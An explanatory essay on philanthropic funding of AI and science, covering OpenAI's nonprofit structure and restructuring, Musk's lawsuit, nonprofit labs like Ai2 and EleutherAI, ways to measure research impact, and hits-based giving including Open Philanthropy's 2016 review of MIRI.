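The non-profit's control had its hardest test in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not have kept OpenAI running without the staff, who expected to sell shares at a high price, or without Microsoft's computers.

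### The 2025 restructuring

Investors wanted ordinary shares, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the company. Former employees and other charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

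The company removed its caps on profits and became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and can remove its members. The foundation initially held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The non-profit gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for a 26% share of whatever the company pays out. Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps had entitled investors and staff to at most $300 billion in total. If the company eventually paid out $200 billion, the non-profit would have received little or nothing under the old rules, but would receive $52 billion under the new ones. If the company paid out $2 trillion, the non-profit would have received $1.7 trillion under the old rules, but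 would receive $520 billion under the new ones. It would receive the same amount under either set of rules if the company paid out about $405 billion.

The real caps were more complicated, and the Foundation also received rights to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the founders designed the caps for a future in which AI produces extreme wealth, and anyone who expects that future should think the non-profit made a bad trade.

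The Foundation nevertheless has more assets than any other American charity. At the end of 2025, its OpenAI shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are growing from a low base. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which cites the New York Times. That includes $250 million in May for studying AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of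 their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule does not cover public charities, and OpenAI's non-profit has filed its taxes as one. Shares in an unlisted company are also hard to sell quickly.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. His two main claims were that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, by violating its legal duty to use donations for the purpose donors gave them, and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves.

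On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that both claims had been brought too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. They had to answer the timing question on the verdict form first, and stop there if the claims were late.

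Musk and OpenAI disagreed about when a charity's change of form becomes a breach. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports. Donors who fear a charity is drifting from its purpose therefore can't safely wait to see how far it goes.

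OpenAI had also argued before the trial that Musk had no right to sue over his cash gifts. Much of the money went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a separate charity that give the donor an immediate tax deduction. That charity owns the money, and the donor can only recommend where it should go. OpenAI's lawyers added that none of the gifts had specific restrictions. The court let the case go to trial, but a donor who wants a say over a charity's future would be wise to put the conditions in writing.

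Only the first phase of the Californian case has ended, although Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) describes the case as closed. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an account by lawyers who followed the court records, reports that by mid-August 2026 the court had not issued the separate final judgment Musk wanted so that he could appeal at once. He and his company xAI still had competition claims pending over OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, and OpenAI had claims against them. The judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything together. A separate competition case that Musk's companies brought in Texas is due for trial in March 2027. These proceedings are unlikely to establish how far a charity may go in turning itself into a business unless an appeal court revives the first claims.

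### How large is the gap?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and about the start of December 2025, according to Transformer. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is nearly 6,800 times Coefficient's average of about $107 million a year.

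This ratio is not very informative. Capital spending buys land, buildings and chips that last for years, and some of it has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The companies expect to recover the money from customers, and they can borrow against that income. Coefficient is only one donor, and its grants mostly pay for people. Its grantees are mostly trying to make AI safer, which is cheaper than building it.

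OpenAI's own finances give a better comparison, since the gifts and investments OpenAI received were for the same purpose. The company raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to OpenAI | $133 million | 2016 to 2020 |
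| Coefficient Giving's grants for advanced AI | More than $205 million | January 2024 to about December 2025 |
| Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI | $1 billion | Announced in 2019 |
| OpenAI's funding round | $122 billion | March 2026 |
| Capital spending planned by four companies | About $725 billion | 2026 |

The round was more than 900 times all the donations OpenAI received in its first five years. It was also about four and a half times what philanthropy gave to all research at American universities and non-profits in 2024. Transformer estimates that training one leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. Everything Coefficient gave to AI in those 23 months would not have covered one such training run.

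### Non-profits that stayed non-profits

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) shows what OpenAI might have become if it had stayed a charity. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and in 2018 he committed $125 million over three years. That is about $42 million a year, more than OpenAI averaged in gifts. Ai2 also had good researchers, and it released its language model ELMo before OpenAI released GPT. OpenAI took the lead because it decided to make one kind of model much larger and then found investors who could pay for it, not because it had richer donors.

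Ai2 now builds the Olmo language models and publishes everything needed to study them, including the training data, the code and copies of each model from different stages of training. Companies that release models for others to use usually keep most of this secret. In March 2025 Ai2 reported that its largest Olmo 2 model beat GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from the previous July, on a set of academic tests. Olmo 3 followed in November. That year Ai2 also won $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, so it no longer depends only on Allen's fortune.

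By a rough calculation, Ai2 trained its largest Olmo 3 model with about a twentieth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it is trained on. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens, which makes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. The best commercial models of 2026 are well beyond GPT-4.

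The gap in ability is smaller than the gap in computing power, because methods improve and spread. Olmo 3 is much better at mathematics than the original GPT-4. Ai2 compares it mainly with other open models of similar size and doesn't claim it matches the best commercial systems.

Volunteers started EleutherAI with even less in 2020, on the chat service Discord, hoping to reproduce GPT-3 and release it freely. They assembled a large public collection of training text, and in 2022 they released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave provided their main computers, so a cash budget would understate what the work cost. EleutherAI became a formal non-profit in 2023, with about two dozen full-time and part-time staff and gifts from several technology companies.

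EleutherAI has since stopped trying to match the largest models. Its Pythia models, released in 2023, have at most 12 billion parameters, but EleutherAI saved each one at 154 points during training so that other researchers can study how abilities develop. Its software for testing language models is also widely used. Both are examples of a charity supplying something companies had little reason to publish.

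Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, enough for roughly 18 months of research. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. It could check the work of an ordinary AI agent. If the agent proposed to delete a set of files, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the agent would have to stop if that probability was above some limit.

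LawZero has so far produced research rather than a system that companies rely on. It doesn't need to beat commercial models at writing or programming, but its estimates have to be good enough to catch a more capable agent's mistakes. If that requires a model nearly as large as the agent, LawZero will face the same costs that led OpenAI to seek investors.

### Building one missing tool

A focused research organisation avoids this problem by building something smaller. It is a temporary non-profit team, run like a start-up, that makes one tool, dataset or method for others to use. Each team typically has tens of millions of dollars and about five years. Adam Marblestone, the scientist who earlier assessed Drexler's nanotechnology, developed the idea with colleagues and now runs Convergent Research, which sets up such teams.

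Marblestone argues that some useful projects suit neither a university nor a company. Students and junior professors need papers with their own names on them, so they are reluctant to spend five years on shared engineering. Investors won't pay for a tool that the team intends to give away. A focused team can employ professional engineers, set a target at the start and close when it has met or missed it.

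E11 Bio, one of the first, wants to make it much cheaper to map the connections between neurons in a brain. Software can trace neurons through microscope images, but it often loses a thin fibre or wrongly joins two cells, and people have to correct these errors by hand. Doing this for a whole mouse brain could cost billions of dollars.

E11's method uses viruses to give each neuron its own random combination of proteins, which works like a barcode. The researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes fine details visible under an ordinary light microscope. They then stain the tissue repeatedly to read the barcodes. If a fibre disappears in one image and another appears further on with the same barcode, the software can match both to the same cell. In a 2025 preprint, the team reported that automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with the cells' shapes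 alone.

That is a clear result on the problem E11 set out to solve, though the team measured it themselves. The sample was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and a whole mouse brain is roughly 50,000 times as large. Nobody has yet shown that the cost falls as much as E11 hopes. But donors can see what they have paid for, and other laboratories can try the method even if E11 closes.

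This approach works when a field is held back by the lack of one tool that a small team can build. It would not have produced ChatGPT, because by 2019 OpenAI's main obstacle was the price of computing power, which it would still have needed after five years.

### Did philanthropy start a technology or lose one?

OpenAI's admirers can say that $133 million in gifts helped start one of the most important technologies of the century. The gifts paid for the first two GPT models and brought together researchers who believed in making models larger, some of whom later founded Anthropic. Investors in 2015 probably would not have funded a laboratory that had no product and promised to share its discoveries.

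The size of that achievement depends on what would have happened otherwise. Google had the transformer, far more computers and, by 2021, a chatbot it had not released to the public. Something like ChatGPT would probably have appeared within a few years anyway. Philanthropy seems to have made it arrive sooner and changed which organisation led the field, which is still an unusually large effect for the money. People who fear advanced AI may well consider that effect harmful, as they might MIRI's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

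Critics say the OpenAI Foundation lost control of what it started, though it still appoints the company's board and owns shares worth more than a thousand times the original gifts. Ai2 has kept its independence, but it has no say over the most powerful models. If OpenAI had also stayed independent, other companies would probably have built those models with no charity involved.

Even so, the critics have the better case about control. OpenAI's founders chose a non-profit so that they could develop AI without needing to earn a return, and the company now has investors who expect one. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company. If the directors delayed a model because they thought it was unsafe, and the company's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose roughly $17 billion,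 about 400 times what it gave away in 2025.

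## What can publications, patents and use by others measure?

OpenAI sells its models, so its sales roughly show how useful people find them. Most research charities sell nothing, so anyone judging their work needs another measure. Papers are the easiest to count, but turning a paper's findings into a working technology takes much more work. Evidence that a company or regulator changed what it does because of the research is a much better measure, though it is much harder to find.

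### Counting papers

A paper count is the number of articles, reports or preprints that an organisation publishes in a given period. It is a reasonable check that the organisation is active. But it gives a paper that nobody reads the same weight as one that starts a new field, and it leaves out software, training, advice and unpublished failed experiments. It is also the easiest measure to inflate, because researchers can split one result into several papers or list one another as authors on papers they barely contributed to.

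AI safety research is unusually hard to count, because a database of journal articles misses most forum posts, preprints and AI companies' technical reports. Including all of these can count the same result several times, as a forum post, then a preprint, then a conference paper. It also gives a post reporting six months of experiments the same weight as one containing opinions written in an afternoon.

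The AI safety dataset counts each preprint once, but its totals depend heavily on which phrases its compiler searched for. Searching for "interpretability" alone returned almost all of general machine learning, so the compiler replaced it with narrower terms. The search for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) found 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. By then RLHF was a standard way to train commercial chatbots, and many of those papers were presumably about improving products. The same search would miss an important safety result published only on a forum, so the count is probably too high in some places and too low in others.

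### Counting citations

A citation is at least a sign that another researcher noticed the paper. Raw citation counts are hard to compare because biologists cite far more papers than mathematicians, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. A field-normalised citation score corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A paper with 30 citations scores 3.0 if the average for its field and year is 10.

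Suppose the same team also wrote a safety test that every large AI company runs before releasing a model, but never published a paper about it. The test would score nothing, although it might matter far more than the paper the team did publish.

The score also depends on which field someone assigns the paper to. If machine learning papers from that year averaged 40 citations and philosophy papers averaged three, a paper with 30 citations would score 0.75 as machine learning and 10 as philosophy. Some papers on AI safety could reasonably go in either field.

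The average citation count is also a poor guide to a typical paper, because a few papers receive most citations. If ten papers have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 13 and 70 citations, the average is 10 and eight of the ten fall below it. An organisation's mean score can therefore depend on one highly cited paper. Evaluators often avoid this by counting how many of the organisation's papers are among the most-cited 1% or 5% for their field and year.

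Timing is harder to correct for. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) analysed 41 million journal articles. It compares novel papers, which combine ideas in unusual ways, with disruptive ones, which lead later researchers to stop citing the older work. Novel papers tended to attract a short burst of attention, while disruptive papers influenced research for much longer. Scientists still cite Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, but citations to most papers peak quickly and then decline.

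An earlier analysis, *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021), found that papers with unusual combinations of ideas are cited less at first but are more likely to become "sleeping beauties", which attract attention many years later. The two analyses seem to disagree about how much early attention unusual papers get, but both suggest that a donor who judges a five-year grant by its citations so far will undervalue some of the research that eventually changes a field's direction.

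Citations also become less informative once careers depend on them. Scientists can raise their citation counts by moving to fashionable subjects, where more papers might cite theirs. According to *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, this crowding has weakened the link between short-term and long-term influence. Members of a small community can also get high counts by citing each other. If critics are right that AI safety is insular, high citation counts within the field are weak evidence that its work has persuaded anyone outside it.

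### Counting patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. It is closer to technology than a paper is, because the inventor has to describe something with a practical use. It does not show that the invention works well or that anyone has bought it. Companies sometimes file patents on trivial changes or to obstruct a competitor. Patent counts are therefore easy to inflate too, although each filing costs money.

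Patent counts miss much of what research charities do. In a podcast series from IFP, an American think tank on innovation policy, the economist Heidi Williams points out that many basic discoveries made at universities can't be patented. Some organisations also choose not to patent their work. EleutherAI gives its models away so that anyone can study them, and a donor who counted patents would penalise it for doing what it set out to do.

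At least 0.2% of American patents since 1976 belong to non-profits outside the universities or acknowledge their support. Each receives about four fewer citations from later patents than similar patents from other owners do. Paying to renew a patent is a sign that its owner finds it valuable, but these patents are no more likely to be renewed than others. The non-profits also do not seem to favour neglected technologies. Only 2.6% of their patents were in areas where nobody else had obtained a patent within a year, compared with 4.8% of a random sample of all patents.

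These figures are a poor test of the donors in this history, though they are discouraging for anyone who hopes that philanthropy produces unusually valuable inventions. They leave out university patents, so they miss most of the research that a foundation like Rockefeller would support. They also include the Battelle Memorial Institute, one of the largest owners of the patents counted. Battelle is legally a non-profit but does a great deal of research under contract, so its patents are weak evidence of what gifts can achieve.

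### Patents that cite papers

Patent applicants list earlier work related to their invention, including scientific papers. Counting these references can show links between research and technology that papers or patents alone don't show. *The citation impact of social sciences and humanities upon patentable technology* (2020) found that patents had cited only 2.7% of papers across all subjects. The share was 4.2% for papers from the health sector and 7.9% for papers from companies.

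*Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found that patents cited about 4% of biomedical papers. Among those, papers that other papers cited often also tended to be cited more by patents, but the relationship was weak. Scientists and inventors evidently find different papers useful, so a citation score is a poor substitute for evidence of practical use.

Counting grants instead of papers gives a much higher figure. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and Columbia examined 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes technology-based economic growth, 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent and 30.8% produced research that private-sector patents cited. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Public Funding Research Key to Advancing Biomedical Innovation*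 argues that counting only the direct patents may "dramatically understate" the value of the research.

The 4% and the 30.8% are compatible because one grant can pay for many papers. If a grant produced ten papers, each with an independent 4% chance of being cited by a patent, the chance that at least one would be cited is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. An organisation that wants to look useful to industry will prefer to report the share of grants.

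A patent may cite a paper only to describe the background or to explain how the invention differs from what came before, so a citation doesn't show that the inventor needed the paper. But applicants add most references to papers, whereas patent examiners add many of the references to earlier patents, so references to papers are somewhat better evidence of what the inventor knew. They are much less useful in fields where companies keep their methods secret, as AI companies often do.

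NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?* reports that federally funded university research is less likely to lead to patents than privately funded research, but more likely to lead to start-ups. "Private" here means industry, which often chooses projects because it expects to use the results, so the finding isn't evidence that charitable gifts lead to patents. The 7.9% figure isn't evidence of that either, because it describes papers by company scientists, whoever paid for them.

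### Tools, trained people and adoption

Software and datasets leave better evidence of use. An evaluator can count downloads, or papers that report results obtained with a tool. But download counts can overstate use. One company can generate thousands of downloads if its automated systems fetch the same program every time they test a piece of code. Some people also buy endorsements on websites where programmers share code. Counts also miss some use, because a laboratory may download a dataset once and use it for years, and companies don't have to report what they use. It's more informative to ask a few important users what they did with the tool and what they would have used instead.

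A training programme can count its graduates and record their jobs and later achievements, but it can improve those results by admitting people who would have done well anyway. One group of biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American research charity, had by the end of their careers trained almost five times as many winners of early-career prizes as other successful biologists had. They may have been excellent teachers, but ambitious students also compete for places in famous laboratories. A fairer test would compare applicants whom a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

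Adoption by practitioners, companies or regulators is usually the most informative of these measures. In medicine, an evaluator can check whether papers are cited in the works doctors consult when deciding how to treat patients, such as UpToDate. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* found that UpToDate cited 37,050 of 2.4 million papers from 2011 to 2020, or about 1.5%. A citation there is direct evidence that the editors thought a paper relevant to practice, though they may cite a trial because it shows that a treatment does not work, which is also useful.

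Most technologies have no similar reference work, so evaluators have to search company policies, technical standards and laws. They also have to check whether adopting an idea changed what the adopter did. An AI company can announce that it uses a charity's safety test and then release its model whatever the result. Adoption also doesn't make an idea good, as the Eugenics Record Office's influence on sterilisation laws showed.

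### Who paid for it?

It is often hard even to tell which donor supported a piece of research. *Mapping philanthropic support of science*, by Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, is one of the largest attempts to trace philanthropic funding for research. They extracted grants from 3.6 million American tax forms covering 2010 to 2019 and found 926,124, worth $208 billion, that involved organisations connected with research or higher education. In recent years these grants totalled about $30 billion a year.

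That figure looks close to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's estimate of $27.0 billion for 2024, but the Alliance tried to estimate research spending, while Shekhtman and his colleagues counted grants to institutions that do research, whatever the grants were for. Only 30 to 40% of the money given to universities was specifically for research, and grants explicitly designated for research or health came to nearly $4 billion a year.

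They also tried to connect donors to papers through the acknowledgements, where scientists thank their funders. Thousands of organisations in the tax data had given to science, but the publication database they used listed only 42 funders as non-profits. Those 42 appeared in 21,472 papers, mostly in medicine, health and biology. A foundation that pays for a building or a professorship may help to produce hundreds of papers without being named in any of them.

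Even a complete set of acknowledgements would not show how much each funder contributed. If a paper lists four funders, all of them can include it in their annual reports, and anyone adding up those reports will count it four times. Giving each funder a quarter of the credit corrects the total, but it gives a donor who paid for a microscope lens as much credit as an agency that paid everyone's salary.

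Research on CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, illustrates the problem. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) compared work at the University of California with work at Harvard, MIT and the Broad Institute, a biomedical centre linked to both universities. Government agencies supported everything from basic biology to applications, while philanthropies concentrated on helping to fund the technology's development. Donors who joined at that stage could list more exciting results, but these depended on basic research paid for mostly by taxpayers. The donors may still have sped up the technology or changed its direction.

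### What did the money change?

As with Weaver's Nobel laureates, a count can't show what funding caused, because funders choose whom to support. *The Impact of National Institutes of Health Funding on U.S. Cardiovascular Disease* found that NIH-funded papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors, meaning that the journals' recent articles receive more citations on average. The paper could not determine whether NIH money improved the research or the NIH picked better scientists, who would have published in those journals with someone else's money.

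Donors also have trouble telling what their gifts achieved. In the tax data, the universities that received the most from philanthropy were generally also those that received the most from the National Science Foundation. A donor who gives to such a university will probably see many good papers afterwards, even if the gift changed nothing. Donors' preference for local and familiar recipients makes the effect of a gift even harder to judge. About 35% of philanthropic grants stayed in the donor's own state, compared with the 5% expected if giving were random. Donors continued 69% of their relationships with recipients the following year, so a long list of successes may partly reflect repeated giving to one strong institution.

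### The Howard Hughes experiment that wasn't quite one

The best comparison of two ways to fund scientists is in biology, where HHMI supports scientists for long periods and lets them choose what to study, while the NIH mostly pays for specific projects. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) asked whether freedom and a tolerance of early failure lead to more important research.

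The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The prizewinners were a strong comparison group, but the HHMI scientists had on average more than twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations before their appointments. They therefore gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records made them plausible HHMI appointees.

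They also compared how each group's output changed over time. Suppose HHMI scientists went from two to six highly cited papers every five years, while similar scientists went from two to three. Output tripled in the first group and rose by half in the second, so the appointment seems to have doubled the number of highly cited papers that HHMI scientists would otherwise have produced.

HHMI scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than the comparison group would predict, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. They took up newer topics and were cited in a wider range of journals. The economists concluded that HHMI had encouraged them to take more risks.

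The increase in failures is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems, because scientists who publish 39% more papers would be expected to have roughly 39% more failures without changing how they work. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a paper was about as likely to fail as before, but about 40% more likely to reach the top 1%. That would be an even better result for HHMI, but the change in topics would then be the main evidence that its scientists took more risks.

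Nintil, a blog about science funding, raises several objections. The comparison works only if HHMI chose people for reasons that show up in data such as publications and past grants. HHMI also interviewed candidates, and its judges could have recognised promise that citation counts don't measure. The groups were still very different at the end of their careers, when the most successful prizewinner had 38 papers in the top 1% and the most successful HHMI scientist had 144. Before any adjustment, HHMI scientists' lead in such papers grew only from 2.28 to 2.65 times the comparison group's average. Career totals include papers from before the appointment, which hides some of the change, but the 96% estimate clearly depends on the adjustments.

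The economists also said the typical NIH project grant lasts three years. Nintil found that fewer than 10% of these grants run for three years or less, and traced the error to data that included grants from as early as 1960. Even so, HHMI was more patient than NIH. It renewed more than 80% of its appointments, against about 30% for NIH grants, and its scientists typically kept their support for 16 years.

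Prestige is another possible explanation, because scientists may cite a paper more often when its author becomes famous. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested this in *Matthew* with papers published before their authors joined HHMI. The appointment could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations must have come from the author's new status. They found a small, short-lived effect. Bob Grant of *The Scientist* reports that it was 12%, based on more than 3,600 papers by 424 HHMI scientists, and larger for papers in new areas and in less famous journals.

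A 12% boost in citations could increase the number of papers in the top 1% by more than 12%, because it lifts some papers from just below the threshold to above it. If the threshold is 200 citations, a paper that would have received 180 now gets about 202. As a rough rule, doubling a high citation threshold leaves about a quarter as many papers above it. On that assumption, 12% more citations would put about 25% more papers above the threshold. Prestige might therefore explain a good part of the 96%, but probably not most of it.

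Nobody can tell from this comparison which part of HHMI's support mattered, because its scientists received more freedom, time and prestige and a good deal of money, and many held NIH grants as well. Under recent terms, each new investigator gets about $11 million over seven years, according to Harvard Medical School. A donor who gave young researchers the same freedom on a small salary might get very different results. Caleb Watney, who co-founded IFP, warns that funding people instead of projects can favour researchers who are already well known. Azoulay has said it is unclear whether the model would work on a much larger scale.

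Other researchers had cited the 2011 paper more than 400 times when the blog Nintil examined it, and Nintil found no published challenge to it. The study is decent evidence that long, flexible support helps outstanding biologists do outstanding work. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the obvious way to test it again would be to study a later cohort of HHMI scientists.

### Choosing a measure

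An organisation that claims to have built a technology should be judged mainly by whether the technology works and whether people use it. Independent tests, sales and regulatory approvals are good evidence. A patent is useful supporting evidence in medicine or engineering, but patents alone do not show that a company has built what it promised, such as a molecular assembler.

Use by outsiders matters most for an organisation that supplies something others build on, and the right measure depends on what it supplies. Field-normalised citations suit a theory or a laboratory method if the evaluator waits long enough and looks for citations from researchers unconnected to the organisation. For a dataset or software, an evaluator should look for results that depended on it. Patents that cite biomedical research can show whether it has reached industry. To judge a training programme, an evaluator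 needs to compare the people it trained with similar people it did not train.

Publications and patents measure very little of the work of organisations that try to steer a technology. An evaluator should look for a particular decision that changed, such as a new clause in a law or a company's delay of a product. The most useful evidence is often a document from before the organisation got involved, such as an earlier draft of the law or the company's original release plan, because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the organisation.

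## How do funders judge research that rarely succeeds?

The Howard Hughes institute could count its scientists' highly cited papers because good biologists write several, but a donor who hopes for one great success in twenty attempts has much less to count. Such a donor practises hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the failures. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy gave this way and said it was willing to make grants with a more than 90% chance of failing. He compared this approach to venture capital, where a few companies earn most of an investor's profit.

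Karnofsky also said that such a funder should not insist on some ordinary safeguards, including strong evidence, expert agreement and a full written justification. He thought these requirements would tend to rule out the biggest successes, such as Katharine McCormick's funding of the pill. However, careless funders ignore the same safeguards. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk they would be right.

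### The expected-value estimate

Expected value is the average result of a gamble over many repetitions, and it lets a funder compare risky grants with safe ones. In Karnofsky's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

For a research grant, the estimate also has to allow for other people's contributions:

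net expected value = chance of success × value of success × share of the credit − cost

Take a $1 million grant to develop a new way of finding hidden flaws in AI systems. If it worked, it would be worth $100 million to society. Other donors are paying for part of the research, and somebody else might have done it later, so the funder claims only 40% of the credit. With a 5% chance of success, the expected benefit is 0.05 × $100 million × 0.4, or $2 million, which is twice the cost. But the answer changes a great deal with the chance of success:

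| Chance of success | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.2 million | −$0.8 million |
| 1% | $0.4 million | −$0.6 million |
| 2.5% | $1 million | 0 |
| 5% | $2 million | $1 million |
| 10% | $4 million | $3 million |

Hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance of success from a 5% chance by reading a proposal for research that nobody has tried. The other two factors in the estimate are also guesses. If all three are twice as high as they should be, the true benefit is an eighth of the estimate, or $250,000.

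These errors don't cancel out, because funders choose the proposals with the highest estimates. For example, a funder's staff might review 100 proposals that each have a 1% chance of success, but estimate their chances at anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. If they approve those they rate above 2.5%, every grant they make will be a mistake, because its true chance is below their threshold. Coefficient Giving says in *Hits-Based Giving*, an update of Karnofsky's essay, that it suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

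Funders can also easily claim too much credit. Coefficient Giving lists David Baker's protein design laboratory, which it first funded in 2017, among its hits, and says the tools he built with its support helped earn him his Nobel Prize. But by 2017 Baker had been designing new proteins for well over a decade, with federal support.

### Why waiting for results teaches little

If ten independent grants each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A good funder is therefore more likely than not to have no successes from them. A funder would need to make 59 such grants to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

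Suppose a donor doesn't know whether her advisers choose projects with a 5% or a 1% chance of success, and thinks the two equally likely. Ten projects would all fail 60% of the time with the better advisers and 90% of the time with the worse ones. After ten failures, she should raise her probability that she has the worse advisers from 50% to only 60%. At least one success among the ten would be stronger evidence, and should make her about 81% confident that she has the better ones.

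Funders learn even less from real grants, because the grants are seldom independent. Ten projects based on the same theory of AI will probably all fail if the theory is wrong.

Funders who make many small grants can more easily judge how often their grants succeed. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supported small, speculative AI safety projects, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, which ran it. If each grant had a 1% chance of being a hit, the fund would expect about eight hits, compared with about 41 if the chance were 5%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. But someone would still have to find out what happened to the 820 projects and decide what counts as a hit. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study of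 this kind.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

A funder that can't wait for results can ask experts to judge the research itself. Open Philanthropy did this thoroughly in 2016 when considering a grant to MIRI. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially good. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, which would better show what further hiring might achieve.

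Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers generally found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from one paper about software that checks mathematical proofs. It described the total output as about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

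MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions with its staff. If that is right, the verdict was weak evidence, because reviewers would have reacted similarly to excellent work. But a funder can't accept this defence from everyone, since a group with worthless ideas could offer it too. The advisers weren't neutral either, as they tended to favour safety research closely connected to the newest AI systems, the main alternative to MIRI's approach. The most optimistic adviser, Paul Christiano, had thought about the subject longest but had also worked with MIRI.

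Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. The funder thought its own assessment might be wrong, valued MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment, and wanted the field to include people with unusual views. It also thought MIRI deserved some compensation for the staff time it had spent on the review.

According to MIRI (2016), this was the largest grant it had ever received, although it followed a mostly unfavourable review. That makes sense for a funder seeking rare but large successes, because a small chance of great value can justify a grant. But it is unclear how bad the review would have had to be for the funder to give MIRI nothing.

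A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. After weighing its technical advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical.

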